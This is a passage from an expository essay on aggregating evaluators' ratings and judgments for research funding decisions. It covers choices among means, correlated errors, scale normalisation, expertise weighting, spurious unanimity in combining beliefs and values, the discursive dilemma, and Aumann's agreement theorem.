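Rabinowicz also asks whether combining value judgments could help a group find the correct ones. That presupposes that such judgments can be correct or incorrect, and that people can be competent at making them. Someone who accepts both assumptions may treat Ana's and Chloe's values as two estimates of a moral truth and hope that averaging cancels their errors, but anyone who rejects either can only treat the average as a compromise.

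### Three averages of 2, 10 and 5,000

Suppose three evaluators rate a project at 2, 10 and 5,000. The arithmetic mean is about 1,671, the geometric mean about 46 and the median 10. If the project costs 100 units, a funder who uses the arithmetic mean will pay for it and a funder who uses either of the others won't.

The arithmetic mean suits a funder who wants to maximise expected value and thinks each of the three evaluators is equally likely to be exactly right. A one-in-three chance of 5,000 adds 1,667 to the expected value, so the other two ratings hardly matter. This is reasonable if the third evaluator may have seen a real chance of a huge success, but much less reasonable if the 5,000 is a careless guess.

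The geometric mean suits errors that multiply. It assumes that an evaluator is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, which seems plausible for people who reach a rating by multiplying several factors, as Leech did. Even then, 46 is an estimate of the median. The expected value is higher, because a true value ten times higher would raise the average far more than one ten times lower would reduce it.

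The median depends on the value of the middle rating and only on the order of the others. The Victorian statistician Francis Galton defended it as the fair result of a vote, because a majority of the voters would consider any other figure too high or too low (Galton, 1907). Karl Pearson reports in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that one of Galton's examples was a jury that has to agree on damages. In the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, Pearson also quotes Galton's complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

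His complaint is easy to check. If the third evaluator types 50,000 instead of 5,000, the arithmetic mean rises to 16,671 and the geometric mean to 100, but the median stays at 10. This makes the median attractive for a compromise between people with different values, since nobody who is already above it can raise it by exaggerating. As an estimate, though, the median discards information about how far apart the ratings are, and it is less precise than the mean when errors are normally distributed.

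Galton's best-known data came from a competition to guess the weight of an ox. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected some errors in the figures and found that the mean guess was exactly right and the median less than 1% too high. Those guesses came from a large crowd estimating a familiar kind of quantity, so the result offers little guidance for three ratings that span a factor of 2,500.

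### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

Errors cancel only if they differ. Suppose each of *n* evaluators makes errors with variance σ² (the average squared error, if errors average zero), and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is ρ. The variance of their mean is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the *n* errors. That variance contains *n* terms of σ², one for each evaluator, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different evaluators. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides its variance by *n*².

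If the evaluators' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging six ratings cuts the variance to a sixth of a single rating's. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls only to 3.5/6, or 58%, of a single rating's, so the six evaluators are equivalent to 6/3.5, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more evaluators of the same kind hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below ρσ². When ρ is 0.5, even a thousand evaluators are equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

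Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, measure the same loss by the equivalent number of independent sources. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, cites research in which managers' sales forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. If the errors in their forecasts were also correlated at 0.6, ten managers would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

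Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, distinguishes lasting biases, which evaluators may share, from chance variation, which they don't. If the correlation between members' biases is 0.9, averaging the ratings of a panel of twelve reduces bias about as much as averaging those of 1.1 independent members would. The chance variation in the average falls to 0.29 of one member's. The panel's average is therefore much steadier than one person's rating but almost as biased.

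Sempere's six researchers belonged to one movement and had read many of the same things, so they probably shared some errors. We can't infer how many from their concordance of 0.70, because evaluators also agree when they are all correct. Measuring ρ requires items whose true value somebody knows. When evaluators differ only in their values, the formula doesn't apply unless one thinks that values can be mistaken.

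### Whose scale counts most

Averages also depend on the units and the range that each evaluator uses. Dana and Emil agreed on the facts but valued health and papers differently. Dana rated project A at 110 and project D at 50, while Emil rated them at 20 and 41. The arithmetic means are 65 for A and 45.5 for D, so A wins. Those ratings used one paper as the unit. If the unit is a year of illness avoided instead, Dana's ratings stay the same, because she thinks a year is worth one paper. Emil's become ten times larger, at 200 for A and 410 for D, because he thinks a paper is worth ten years. The means are now 155 for A and 230 for D, so D wins, although neither evaluator has changed their mind.

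Economists and philosophers have long worried about how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that each person's preferences can be represented by a number, their utility, but the unit of that number is arbitrary. If Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, we can't tell from their preferences alone whether hers is twice as strong as his.

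The geometric mean isn't affected by the choice of units, so it puts A slightly ahead of D whether Dana and Emil count in papers or in years. But it averages logarithms, so an evaluator whose ratings span a wider range still has more influence. On Sempere's figures, Leech's wide range gave his differences roughly two and a half times as much influence as Moorhouse's.

Readers of the 2022 study and Sempere himself discussed three remedies. Grilo proposed z-scores. Sempere replied that for his next version he was using shares, which divide each rating by the total of that evaluator's ratings. Another suggestion was to take logarithms, rescale them so that everyone's have the same spread, and turn the result back into ordinary numbers. In an invented example, Hana and Igor rank three projects in opposite orders, and Igor's range is the wider:

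| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana's rating | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Igor's rating | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Arithmetic mean | 50.5 | 55 | 5,000.5 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| Average z-score | 0.35 | −0.65 | 0.30 |
| Average share | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Rescaled logarithms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both unadjusted means follow Igor's order. Z-scores put A narrowly first, shares put C narrowly first, and rescaled logarithms produce a three-way tie.

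Z-scores give each evaluator's ratings the same variance. *Statistical normalization methods* argues that equal variance is the most plausible way to give everyone "equal say". That is a good reason to use z-scores for a compromise, but a weaker one when the evaluators are estimating a fact, because the better-informed person should then count for more. Z-scores also lose the original scale's zero point, so a project with an average of 0.30 is above the middle of the set but may still be worthless.

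Shares are easier to interpret, because each evaluator in effect has 100 points to hand out. However, they depend on which projects are in the set. Suppose someone adds a project that Hana and Igor both consider exactly as good as C. Igor now splits most of his points between the two, C's average share falls to 25%, and A moves into first place with 45%. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that any such adjustment that respects the Pareto principle and doesn't let one person dictate the result will sometimes let an irrelevant option change the result, and will sometimes reward people for lying about their values.

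Mohammadi and colleagues argue against ever taking the arithmetic mean of shares, because only the ratios between shares carry information. They recommend the geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 100%. For Hana and Igor that gives 7%, 22% and 71%. These are the unadjusted geometric means expressed as shares, so Igor's wide range dominates again. Their advice fits shares that express relative importance. But if the shares are proposals for dividing a budget, the arithmetic mean makes sense, since it is the division that would result if each evaluator controlled an equal part of the money.

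Rescaled logarithms remove differences in range most thoroughly. They are the right choice if Igor's wide range is only a habit, but not if he has reasons for it, as Leech does.

### Projects that do harm

None of the methods based on ratios or logarithms work well for a harmful project. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, and the geometric mean of −10 and 40 would be the square root of −400, which is not a real number. With three evaluators, the geometric mean can be defined but misleading. Ratings of −10, −10 and 40 have a product of 4,000, so their geometric mean is about 16, and a project that two of the three evaluators consider harmful appears to be good. A single rating of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, so any evaluator can veto a project.

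Shares also fail when gains and losses nearly cancel. An evaluator who rates three projects at 10, −9 and 1 has a total of 2, so the shares are 500%, −450% and 50%. Adding a constant to make every rating positive doesn't help, because the choice of constant changes all the ratios.

Sempere had this problem when he moved from single numbers to ranges of possible values, some of which had negative means. He combined the evaluators' distributions into a mixture, which is like picking an evaluator at random and then drawing a value from that person's distribution. A mixture can represent harm as negative values, but its mean is the arithmetic mean of the evaluators' means, so whoever uses the largest numbers dominates again. The median also works with negative ratings, and one evaluator's large numbers affect it less.

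### Weighting by expertise

Giving more weight to the evaluator who knows the most is worthwhile only if the funder can reliably identify that person. Suppose three evaluators make independent errors, with a variance of 1 for the best evaluator and 4 for each of the others. Equal weights give a mean with a variance of 1. The ideal weights, in the ratio 4:1:1, reduce it to 0.67, but giving the large weight to the wrong person raises it to 1.92.

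Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, describe a way to weight experts by their performance. Experts give ranges for the quantities of interest and for some "seed" questions from their own field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will learn. Each expert's weight depends on how often the true answers fall within their ranges and on how narrow those ranges are. In 27 of 45 panels, the weighted combination scored better than both an equally weighted combination and the best single expert. In another 15, it gave all the weight to one expert. Equal weights did best in one panel, and the best single expert did best in two.

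Those results make the weights look better than they are, because the weights were tested on the same seed questions used to set them. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that methods always do better on the data used to fit them. In one panel, on office rents in Dutch cities, the equally weighted central estimates were slightly closer to the actual rents, although the performance-weighted ranges scored better overall. Someone who only wants a single number may gain less from the weights than the scores imply.

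There are few seed questions for the value of research, since nobody has a list of documents with known counterfactual values. Cooke and Goossens advise against performance-based weighting where no relevant seed questions exist. Reputation is a poor substitute, and Gaba recommends equal weights unless there is a very good reason to depart from them. Even proven experts should get extra weight only on factual questions. Knowing how often drug trials succeed doesn't entitle someone to more weight on how much a year of illness matters, which is one reason to average beliefs and values separately.

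### The odd one out

Many statisticians would drop the 5,000 from the ratings of 2, 10 and 5,000, which would leave an arithmetic mean of 6. A less drastic method from Mohammadi and colleagues gives less weight to evaluators whose ratings are far from the majority's. They also suggest using it to find which evaluators the group should ask to explain their ratings, which seems the better use when there are only a few evaluators. One can recognise a slip among hundreds of ratings because one can see what ordinary errors look like, but when there are only three, the evaluator with the extreme rating may be the only person who noticed something, as on a hiring panel where the extreme score proved right.

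How much weight an outlier deserves depends partly on what the average is for. Cooke and Goossens quote guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission under which an outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. The aim was to represent the opinion of the whole expert community, in which such views are rare. If the aim is to estimate the truth, an outlier may deserve more than an equal share. Suppose five evaluators make errors with a correlation of 0.5 and a sixth, equally accurate, makes independent errors. Together, the five provide only as much information as 5/3 independent evaluators, so the best weight for the sixth is 1/(1 + 5/3), or 37.5%, compared with 17% in a simple average. However, it is hard to know whether the sixth is as accurate as the others.

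Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, followed 227 biomedical grants. Those with better mean scores later earned more citations, but disagreement between reviewers did not predict citations. The sample can't settle whether disputed projects do unusually well, because a proposal with one enthusiast and many doubters rarely got funded. Most of the strong disagreement in the data came from a single poor score among good ones.

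Scientists seem to want funders to take more notice of disagreement. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked experienced biomedical researchers to choose between proposals with invented panel scores on a nine-point scale. The researchers would accept an average 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance, and this preference was strongest among those closest to the proposal's field. But when they had to cut their budgets, they tended to drop the disputed proposals. These choices show experts' preferences rather than which proposals would succeed, but they suggest that an average alone leaves out information experts would use.

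### When an average needs its spread

A funder can safely use an average alone if every evaluator's rating would lead to the same decision. If a project costs 1 unit, ratings of 2, 10 and 5,000 all support funding it. If it costs 100, the decision depends on which evaluator the funder believes and which average it uses, so reporting only the geometric mean, 46, hides the main finding. The usual 95% confidence interval for that mean, calculated from the logarithms of the ratings, runs from about 0.002 to 1.3 million.

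The spread also matters when ratings form two clusters. If three evaluators rate a project at 1 and three at 9, the average is 5, a rating none of them gave. Such a split may come from one missing fact or from opposed values, and a funder who sees only the 5 has no reason to ask which. The spread matters too when some evaluators think a project is harmful, whatever its average. With six evaluators or fewer, it is simplest to print all the ratings and note which average was used.

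Gaba warns that a small spread is less reassuring than it looks if the evaluators share errors. Shared errors move all the ratings together, so they don't show up as disagreement. If six evaluators' errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the variance among their ratings is on average σ²/2. The textbook method for independent errors divides that by six, which gives σ²/12 for the variance of the mean. The true variance is 3.5σ²/6, seven times larger, so the margin of error should be about 2.6 times as wide as the one the funder would calculate from the ratings.

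## When agreement hides disagreement: combining beliefs and values

If a panel averages its members' beliefs and values separately and judges a project by those averages, it may reject one that every member wants to fund.

### A merger that both evaluators support

Farah and Goran, two invented evaluators, are rating a proposal to merge two research institutes. The merged institute will focus on either basic research (event S) or applied research. Farah cares about basic research, so she values the merger at +1 if S happens and −3 if it doesn't. Goran cares about applied research, so he values it at −3 if S happens and +1 if it doesn't. Both value keeping the institutes separate at 0.

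Farah gives S a probability of 0.9 and Goran gives it 0.1, so each expects to get the institute they want.

| | Probability of S | Value if S | Value if not S | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 0.9 | 1 | −3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Goran | 0.1 | −3 | 1 | 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1 |

Both evaluators rate the merger 0.6, so a funder who sees only the ratings will approve it. If the funder instead averages the evaluators' beliefs and values first, the result is −1 and the funder will reject the merger. Changing the average probability of S wouldn't change this result, because the average value is −1 whether or not S happens.

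The two methods give different results because each evaluator puts a high probability on the outcome they like. For each outcome, the average of the evaluators' products of probability and value exceeds the product of their average probability and average value by the covariance, which measures how much probability and value rise and fall together across evaluators. Here the covariance is 0.8 for each of the two outcomes, which adds up to the gap of 1.6 between −1 and 0.6. If Farah and Goran had the same beliefs, or the same values, the covariance would be zero and the methods would give the same result.

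Suppose Farah now shows Goran some evidence, and he comes to agree that S has a probability of 0.9. His rating falls to 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6, while hers stays at 0.6. Settling their factual disagreement has ended their agreement about the merger. No shared probability would lead both of them to approve, since Farah approves only if the probability of S is above 0.75 and Goran only if it is below 0.25. Anyone who judged the discussion by whether the ratings moved closer together would call it a failure, even if the evidence was good.

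The conflict can also arise between two options that nobody considers harmful. In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl adapts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob choose between *x* and *y*, and every possible outcome has a positive value for both. Alice expects 4.4 from *x* and 5.0 from *y*, and Bob expects 4.1 and 6.9, so both prefer *y*. But averaging their beliefs and averaging their values gives *x* an expected value of 6 and *y* only 4.45.

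### Why no better rule solves the problem

One might hope to avoid the conflict with a cleverer rule than simple averaging. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this is impossible under these assumptions:

- Every member has probabilities for events and values for outcomes, and ranks options by expected value. The group must do the same, with one set of probabilities and one set of values.
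- The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If the members all have the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group obeys the Pareto principle, so it never chooses an option when all its members prefer another.

If a rule meets these conditions whatever the members believe and value, it must always take the group's beliefs from the same member, whom theorists call a dictator.

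We can use Farah and Goran to sketch why. The argument relies on the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that if a group ranks options by expected value and respects unanimity about gambles with agreed odds, its values must be a weighted sum of its members' values.

Suppose the group settles on a probability of 0.85 for S. This probability can't depend on anyone's values, so we can change the stakes without changing it. Now suppose the loss for the disappointed evaluator rises from 3 to 8.9. Farah and Goran both still approve of the merger, but barely, since its value to each of them is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8.9 = 0.01. At a probability of 0.85, however, the merger is worth −0.485 on Farah's values and about −7.4 on Goran's. Both are negative, so the group must reject the merger however it weights the two sets of values.

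The same argument excludes every probability between 0.1 and 0.9 if the loss is close enough to 9. Probabilities outside that range fail too, because the group would accept or refuse some bets against the wishes of both members, even when they value the prizes alike. That leaves only Farah's belief, 0.9, and Goran's, 0.1. The full theorem also shows that the group must adopt the same member's belief whatever the two members believe.

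That member also ends up controlling the values, at least in this example. If the group adopts Farah's 0.9, the merger with the larger loss is worth 0.01 on her values and −7.91 on Goran's. The group can approve it only if Goran's values have less than about 0.13% of the weight, and that limit falls to zero as the loss approaches 9. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) cites a general result of this kind, which the economist Philippe Mongin proved in 1998. Roughly, if no member's probabilities can be built from the other members', and the same is true of their values, the group has to take both its beliefs and its values from one member, a dictator.

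Hylland and Zeckhauser's rule has to work for every possible panel, but even a compromise designed just for Farah and Goran is impossible. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed this in 1989, in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*. When two people differ in both their probabilities and their values but agree that some outcome is better than another, the only expected-value rankings that respect everything they agree on are their own two rankings. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a much more general class of preferences, so giving up strict expected-value reasoning doesn't easily avoid the problem.

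### Whether such agreement should bind the group

Mongin thought the Pareto principle was the assumption to give up. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), which he wrote in 1997, he called it "spurious unanimity" when people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. His main example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want foreign goods and techniques to replace the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring them in. Others treasure the old way of life, and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it if they agree. Mongin held that the organisation should give their agreement no weight.

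He argued that a group needs reasons for its judgments, and that someone's preference for an option is not in itself a reason for the group to choose it. The group must therefore look at the members' own reasons, which in this case contradict each other. So the members' agreement doesn't settle whether the bridge is a good idea.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. They can't both be right, and if they had similar beliefs there would be no duel. Panels can also agree on a procedure only because their members hold conflicting beliefs. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of a proposal all vote for a two-thirds rule because each camp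 believes it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

Mongin shows that in the standard theory any difference in probabilities can produce this kind of agreement, provided the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose Farah now gives S a probability of 0.9 and Goran gives it 0.8. A project could produce the outcome Farah prefers if S happens and a lottery with a 59% chance also comes up, and produce the outcome Goran prefers otherwise. Farah puts the chance of her outcome at 53%, and Goran puts it at 47%. If each gains 1 from their preferred outcome and loses 1 from the other, both approve.

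There are still good reasons to keep the Pareto principle. Metschl points out that the members may insist on their choice even when they know how much their reasons differ, and it is not clear what entitles a planner to overrule them. Overruling them also gives power to whoever estimates their beliefs and values, and those estimates can be wrong.

Some economists go further and reject the idea of spurious unanimity, according to *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021). We can't infer probabilities from choices alone unless we assume that a person values a prize equally whatever else happens. Someone who bets on S may think it likely, or may just have more use for the money if S happens. An economist who trusts only choices therefore has no basis for calling an agreement spurious. This objection has less force for a panel because we can ask evaluators for their probabilities, but, as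 we have seen, people may invent probabilities to fit a rating they already have in mind.

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, argues that the Pareto principle is strong when members are choosing for themselves and will live with the result, but weak when they share responsibility for a decision on behalf of others, as judges do. Most evaluators of grants and papers are closer to judges. Goran's −3 is his opinion of how bad an institute for basic research would be, not a loss he is free to risk. A funder who asked for that opinion should want to know that either Farah or Goran will end up thinking the merger was a serious mistake.

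Mongin's argument is less convincing where nobody is uncertain. In another version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One camp wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks that its gain outweighs its loss. Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. However, the camps have made an ordinary compromise. Everyone agrees on the effects and rates the bridge above zero overall, so its rating under any weighted average of their values is also above zero, and the funder has no competing calculation that favors refusing.

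### Respecting only some agreements

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the Pareto principle for options on which the members agree about all the relevant probabilities. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group that ranks options by expected value meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities and its values are a linear combination of the members' values. (A linear combination multiplies each member's number by a weight and adds up the results.)

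The theorem allows the two sets of weights to differ, so a panel may rely mainly on its experts for the facts and give everyone an equal say on values. Without further conditions, it also allows a dictator or even negative weights. With equal weights, the group rejects both the merger and the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler stress that they object only to using the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not to the duel itself. But a group that has to rank every option can't stay neutral, and averaging will give it a definite answer.

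Other proposals test a unanimous preference by changing the members' beliefs. Metschl describes one from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who would respect a preference only if each member would still hold it after adopting any other member's probabilities. This test uses the same swap of beliefs that separated Dana's disagreement with Emil into facts and values. The merger fails the test because Farah would rate it −2.6 with Goran's beliefs.

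Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a more lenient test. They would respect a unanimous preference if at least one probability could justify it for everybody. In one example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks the chance of success is 0.9 but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 0.3 but is willing to invest in return for half the profit. The deal makes sense for both of them at either probability.

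A bet between two people on the price of oil fails the test because no shared probability would make both of them want it. The merger fails for the same reason, because no probability is both above 0.75 and below 0.25.

If we change Goran's values to −1 if S happens and +6 if it doesn't, the two tests give different results. He now approves if the probability of S is below about 0.86, so at 0.8 he and Farah would both be in favour. Their agreement therefore passes the no-betting test, but it still fails Levi's test because Farah would oppose the merger on Goran's probability of 0.1. Neither of them believes that the probability is 0.8. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accept this because, once we admit that any member may be wrong, we can hardly rule out that they all are.

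The no-betting test is practical for a panel because it requires the members' values but not their probabilities. Its main limitation is that it only shows whether to trust an existing agreement. A panel whose members disagree about the merger, or one that must rank twenty proposals, needs another method.

### Groups that learn

A panel that averages beliefs linearly may contradict itself when it receives new information. Dietrich shows this with a version of the duel that has three possibilities: the first man wins because he is stronger, the second wins because he is stronger, or the second wins because he has a better weapon. The first man gives these possibilities probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second man gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. Both then learn that neither has a better weapon. Each follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, by dropping the third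 possibility and scaling up the other two until they total 100%.

| Chance that the first man would win | Before the news | Average of the men's new beliefs | Group's old belief, revised by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 85% | 94% | |
| Second man | 15% | 50% | |
| Linear average | 50% | 72% | 83% |
| Geometric average | 50% | 80% | 80% |

The linear average is 72% if the group averages after the news and 83% if it averages before. In Dietrich's version the second man doesn't mind dying, and the men's average values are 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The duel is therefore worth −0.19 at 72% and 0.08 at 83%, so the group's decision depends on when it averages.

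The geometric average, rescaled so that the group's probabilities add up to 100%, is 80% in either order.

Dietrich proves that this is the only solution for a group that wants to be consistent in both ways. Suppose a group ranks options by expected value, revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and doesn't change its preferences abruptly when its members' preferences change slightly. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are indifferent between them and agree on every probability. It must then average values linearly and beliefs geometrically, though it may weight the members unequally. The theorem doesn't hold when there are exactly two possibilities, as with the merger, but the geometric average of Farah's and Goran's beliefs is 0.5 anyway, so the merger is still worth −1.

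Dietrich requires agreement on every probability because people can agree on the probability relevant to a decision for contradictory reasons. In his example, everyone is confident that leaving the European Union would harm the British economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers predicted harm and were right, while others think the advisers wrongly denied that there would be any. Under Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's condition, this would count as genuine agreement.

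Geometric averaging also has drawbacks. If one member assigns a possibility zero probability, the average is zero too, as with ratings, unless that member's beliefs have no weight. The result can also change when someone splits one possibility into two, whereas a linear average doesn't change if the members' other probabilities stay the same. Dietrich replies that people often revise their other probabilities when they consider a finer list. Linear averaging seems good enough for a panel that rates a set of proposals once. The geometric average has a clearer advantage for a panel that plans its later decisions around results it hasn't yet seen.

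Neither average works well when members have private evidence, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Suppose an urn contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, then state the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%.

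If both people say 10%, both averages are 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can tell that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. The two people would conclude the same if they heard each other's answers. Mongin concludes that even a unanimous opinion about probabilities need not bind the group, which also counts against restricted versions of the Pareto principle that rely on such opinions. Evaluators who have read different studies may be in a similar position, so they should exchange their evidence before anyone averages their probabilities.

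### Evaluators who won't commit to one probability

Some evaluators can only give a range for a probability, such as 0.2 to 0.8. A cautious evaluator then calls one option at least as good as another only if its expected value is at least as high at every probability in the range. Ranges make the Pareto principle easier to satisfy. Later work summarises *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) as finding that a group can respect the principle and still count everyone's values if the members' ranges share at least one probability.

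In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (December 2025), Kurata and Nakamura found that the difficulty returns if the group must also respect its members' doubts. They propose that if no member is willing to call X at least as good as Y, the group may not do so either. They prove that this condition usually forces the group to take its values from a single member, even when all the members have the same range of probabilities. The exception is a group that counts only the values of members who share one exact probability. The proof assumes that each member cares about some difference between outcomes to which the others are indifferent.

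In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob. In the other, these values are swapped. Both put the probability of the first state between 0.2 and 0.8. Ann expects the reform to be worth 10 to her if the probability is 0.8, and Bob expects the same for himself if it is 0.2, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. Yet the average value of the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that averages their values must prefer the status quo.

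Kurata and Nakamura consider this another case of spurious unanimity, because Ann and Bob have the same range but base their doubts on opposite ends of it. They suggest respecting shared doubts only when the members rank the relevant outcomes alike. The group's range must then be fairly wide. However we pick one probability from each member's range, the group's range must include some weighted average of those picks. On a grant panel, two reviewers who both answer "can't say" may have opposite worries, and it would be a mistake to count their answers as one shared doubt.

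### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Panels that vote yes or no can have the same problem. Suppose three evaluators vote on whether a project will work and whether it is worth doing, and each supports funding only if both answers are yes.

| | Will it work? | Is it worth doing? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 3 | No | Yes | No |
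| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel agrees by two to one that the project will work, and by two to one that it is worth doing, but votes two to one against funding it. Legal scholars and philosophers call this the doctrinal paradox or the discursive dilemma. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, distinguish two voting procedures. In a premise-based procedure, the panel votes on the reasons and derives its decision from those votes. In a conclusion-based procedure, it votes directly on the decision.

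A premise-based procedure can even overturn a unanimous verdict when there are three questions. Nehring imagines a journal that accepts a paper only if it is valid, novel and of significant interest. One referee doubts only the paper's validity, another only its novelty and the third only its interest. All three recommend rejection, but the paper passes each criterion by two votes to one, so the majority opinions imply that the journal should accept it. This can't happen with two questions, because any two majorities of the same panel share at least one member, who would answer yes to both.

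The journal could avoid the problem by requiring more than two-thirds of the referees to say yes to each question. If acceptance requires a yes to all *K* questions, the share must exceed 1 − 1/*K*. More complicated standards may have no such remedy. For example, if a project must meet any two of four criteria, Nehring shows that every rule for combining the votes on each criterion can overturn a unanimous verdict, unless it makes one member a dictator.

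Before choosing, the editor should find out why the referees doubted different things. If each is a specialist who found a real flaw that the others missed, the unanimous rejection is probably right. If the doubts are mostly random error, then on each point the two referees who saw no problem are more likely to be right than the one who did.

Bovens and Rabinowicz also compared the accuracy of the two procedures for questions that have a right answer. They report in *Democracy and Argument* that voting on the reasons is clearly better if the panel wants to be right for the right reasons. If only the decision matters, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. A small calculation shows how. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and that all their errors are independent. The panel then makes the right funding decision this often:

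| Correct answers | Voting on the reasons | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes, so the panel should fund | 61% | 49% |
| One yes and one no | 83% | 89% |
| Both no | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the reasons is better at recognising good projects, and voting on the conclusion is better at rejecting bad ones. If all four combinations of answers are equally common, the two procedures are almost equally accurate, at about 81% each. A panel that sees mostly weak proposals would make fewer mistakes by voting on the conclusion, although it would miss more of the good ones. If each evaluator is right 80% of the time, voting on the reasons is slightly more accurate overall, at 90% against 89%.

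de Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, reach a more favourable result for voting on the reasons, which they find more efficient in a group of any finite size. But their voters share a common interest and choose their votes rationally to serve it, whereas the evaluators in the calculation simply report their opinions. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) also favour voting on the reasons when a panel cares about both the decision and the grounds for it, though they warn that the procedure is not always easy to carry out.

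These comparisons assume that each question has a correct answer. If "Is it worth doing?" has no correct answer, a majority vote on it shows only which values prevailed.

Voting on the reasons also gives evaluators an incentive to misreport their views. Evaluator 2 believes the project will work but doesn't think it is worth doing. An honest vote from Evaluator 2 leads to funding, but a false "no" on whether the project will work prevents it. The panel would then record a factual doubt that only one of its three members has.

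## Whether rational evaluators should converge

Unlike Evaluator 2, Ana and Ben have no reason to hide their honest opinions. They respect each other's judgment and differ only over the chance that the report will lead to a good grant, which Ana puts at 1% and Ben at 0.1%. If they talk for an hour and neither changes their estimate, at least one of them seems to have failed to learn something. A well-known theorem supports this impression, but few discussions meet all its conditions.

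### People who cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability if:

- they have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would hold without any private information;
- each of them revises the prior by Bayes' rule, which yields a posterior;
- their posteriors are common knowledge, so that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

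The two people may have completely different private information, and they never need to reveal it. The proof starts with the set of all possibilities that remain open given what is common knowledge between them. The first person's posterior must be the same number, *q*₁, whichever of these possibilities is true, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given the whole set is an average of these posteriors, so it is also *q*₁. By the same argument, it equals the second person's posterior, *q*₂. Both calculations use the same prior and the same set of possibilities, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal.

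Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In one of Aumann's examples, a number is drawn at random from 1 to 4. Julia can tell only whether it is in the lower or upper half, and Karl can tell only whether it is 4. Each estimates the probability that the number is 1 or 4. The number is in fact 1, so Julia's probability is 1/2 and Karl's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But for all Karl knows, the number is 3, in which case Julia couldn't tell whether he had seen a 4. Once he says "1/3" aloud, she would be able to rule out 4, and if the number were 3, her probability would drop to 0. It stays at 1/2, so Karl rules out 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

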